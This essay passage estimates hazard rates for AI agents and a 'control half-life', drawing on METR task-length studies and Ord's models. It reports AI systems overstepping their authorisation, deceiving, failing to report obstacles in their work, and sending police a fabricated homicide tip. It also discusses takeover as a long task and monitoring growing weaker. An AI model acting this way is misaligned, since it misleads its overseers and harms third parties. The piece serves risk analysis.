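The best measurements of a hazard rate in AI track how often agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, fail at their work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR, compared agents' success on 170 tasks with the time people need to do them. The tasks covered software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The longer a task takes people, the less often agents complete it.

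Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant hazard rate fits these results about as well as the more complicated curve that Kwa and colleagues had used. The clock in his model is human working time, however fast the agent works. If H is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, then for a task of length t:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/H)

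H is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, H was 59 minutes, so its success rate should fall to 25% on tasks of about two hours. The formula also predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks. The measured task length for that success rate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them ruins the whole. If so, these agents were poor at recovering from their own mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At 12 hours they still completed more than 20%, compared with the roughly 6% that a constant hazard would have produced. People may have been better at correcting errors, or the data may have mixed people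 of different ability. Ord warned in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could distort the curves for AI in the same way.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. If an agent completes a task half the time, its chance of completing one twice as long is 35% when k is 0.6, compared with 25% when the hazard is constant.

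Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of this kind can't establish that the hazard falls. Agents tend to fail harder tasks early, so the tasks they are still working on later are easier, and the average hazard falls even if it is constant within every task. Simulated data with a constant hazard in each task gave a k of 0.53, lower than the typical estimate for real agents.

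Running the same task more than once helps separate the two effects. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at hour-long tasks. Two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if each attempt is a coin toss, but 50% of the time if the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no reliable sign of a falling hazard in any model. Zhao did find evidence of a rising hazard for five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases. The newer release gave mixed results, and the evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Even a real rise might only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time.

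*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) supports Ord's original idea with evidence from other tasks. It covers 10,664 runs at different task lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell by a fixed proportion with each added unit of length, as a constant hazard implies. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, so an overseer who had seen only the shorter tasks would have had no warning.

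Rare failures matter most for permanent control, and they are the hardest to estimate from the data. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure how long a task agents can complete 95% of the time. Ord notes that for a 99% success rate, the Weibull curve gives a task length only a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and that neither curve has more support from the data.

### Why a failed task isn't a loss of control

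When an agent fails to repair a program, people can still stop the agent, correct it or give the work to someone else, so most failed tasks aren't even lapses of control. Ord's half-life therefore can't substitute for the control half-life, although the mathematics is the same.

The two can even move in opposite directions, because seizing control would itself be a long task. If it required the equivalent of 1,000 hours of human work, then under Ord's formula an AI with a half-life of one hour would have practically no chance of succeeding. An AI with a half-life of 500 hours would have a 25% chance, and one with a half-life of 5,000 hours an 87% chance. A more reliable AI is more useful as an overseer, but also more dangerous if it has the wrong goals.

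### Successive models in 2026

Tests of a model's behaviour bear more directly on control, and OpenAI's releases in late 2026 show that results can change from one generation to the next. In one test, the company gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the released product. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none.

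But OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), people had expected it to be much better at working without human help.

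GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. It did worse on two tests because it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

Behaviour improved sharply, then got worse, then returned to roughly the earlier level, all within a few months, so a good result for one model didn't guarantee a good result for its successor. But OpenAI found the problem before release and didn't release the model, which is how burn-in should work. The step risk depends on how often developers produce a bad generation and how often their tests miss it. GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that bad generations occur and that tests can catch one.

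Even GPT-6 Astra's 0% doesn't mean the true rate is zero. After 1,000 independent trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failure-free trials, all representative of real use.

Some lapses are discovered only afterwards. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

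In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness account of an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, more than ten weeks later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

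People noticed and repaired this lapse, and it did no serious harm, partly because of a spam filter. The delay matters more than the tip. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a leading model now stays the newest for about ten weeks. If developers need that long to find a fault, they may have built the next generation before they learn what was wrong with the current one.

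The models' behavior also made these faults easier to find than they might have been. When Anthropic assessed more serious cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier, it found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. If a future system did conceal evidence, lapses could go unrepaired for much longer.

### From lapses to a hazard rate

Evidence like this can show whether some of the risk is rising or falling. If each new model went beyond its instructions less often on the same tests, that would be a reason to think lapses were becoming rarer per task. The total number could still rise if people used the models far more. The results from 2026 are mixed, and falling lapse rates would be less reassuring if people also became worse at noticing lapses. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security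 Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

Calculating a hazard rate from a lapse rate requires knowing what share of lapses is beyond repair. None of the 2026 lapses was beyond repair, but today's models probably could not take control permanently even if they tried, so this is little evidence about the share for a superintelligence.

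Even with a record of real superintelligences, it would take a long time to estimate the risk per replacement well, because there would be so few generations. Twenty successful replacements in a row would still be compatible with a 14% risk at each one, which would give control a half-life of about five generations. Showing that the risk was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 replacements without a permanent loss. These would all have to be similar enough to count as repetitions of the same trial, but developers replace a system mainly to get a different one.

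Replacing an AI system can therefore leave people less safe and also less informed about the system they rely on. If a system runs unchanged for a century, people have a century of evidence about it, but that evidence applies to its successor only as far as the two designs are alike. Smaller changes would keep more of the evidence relevant, and longer intervals would give people time to find the faults of one generation before they build the next.
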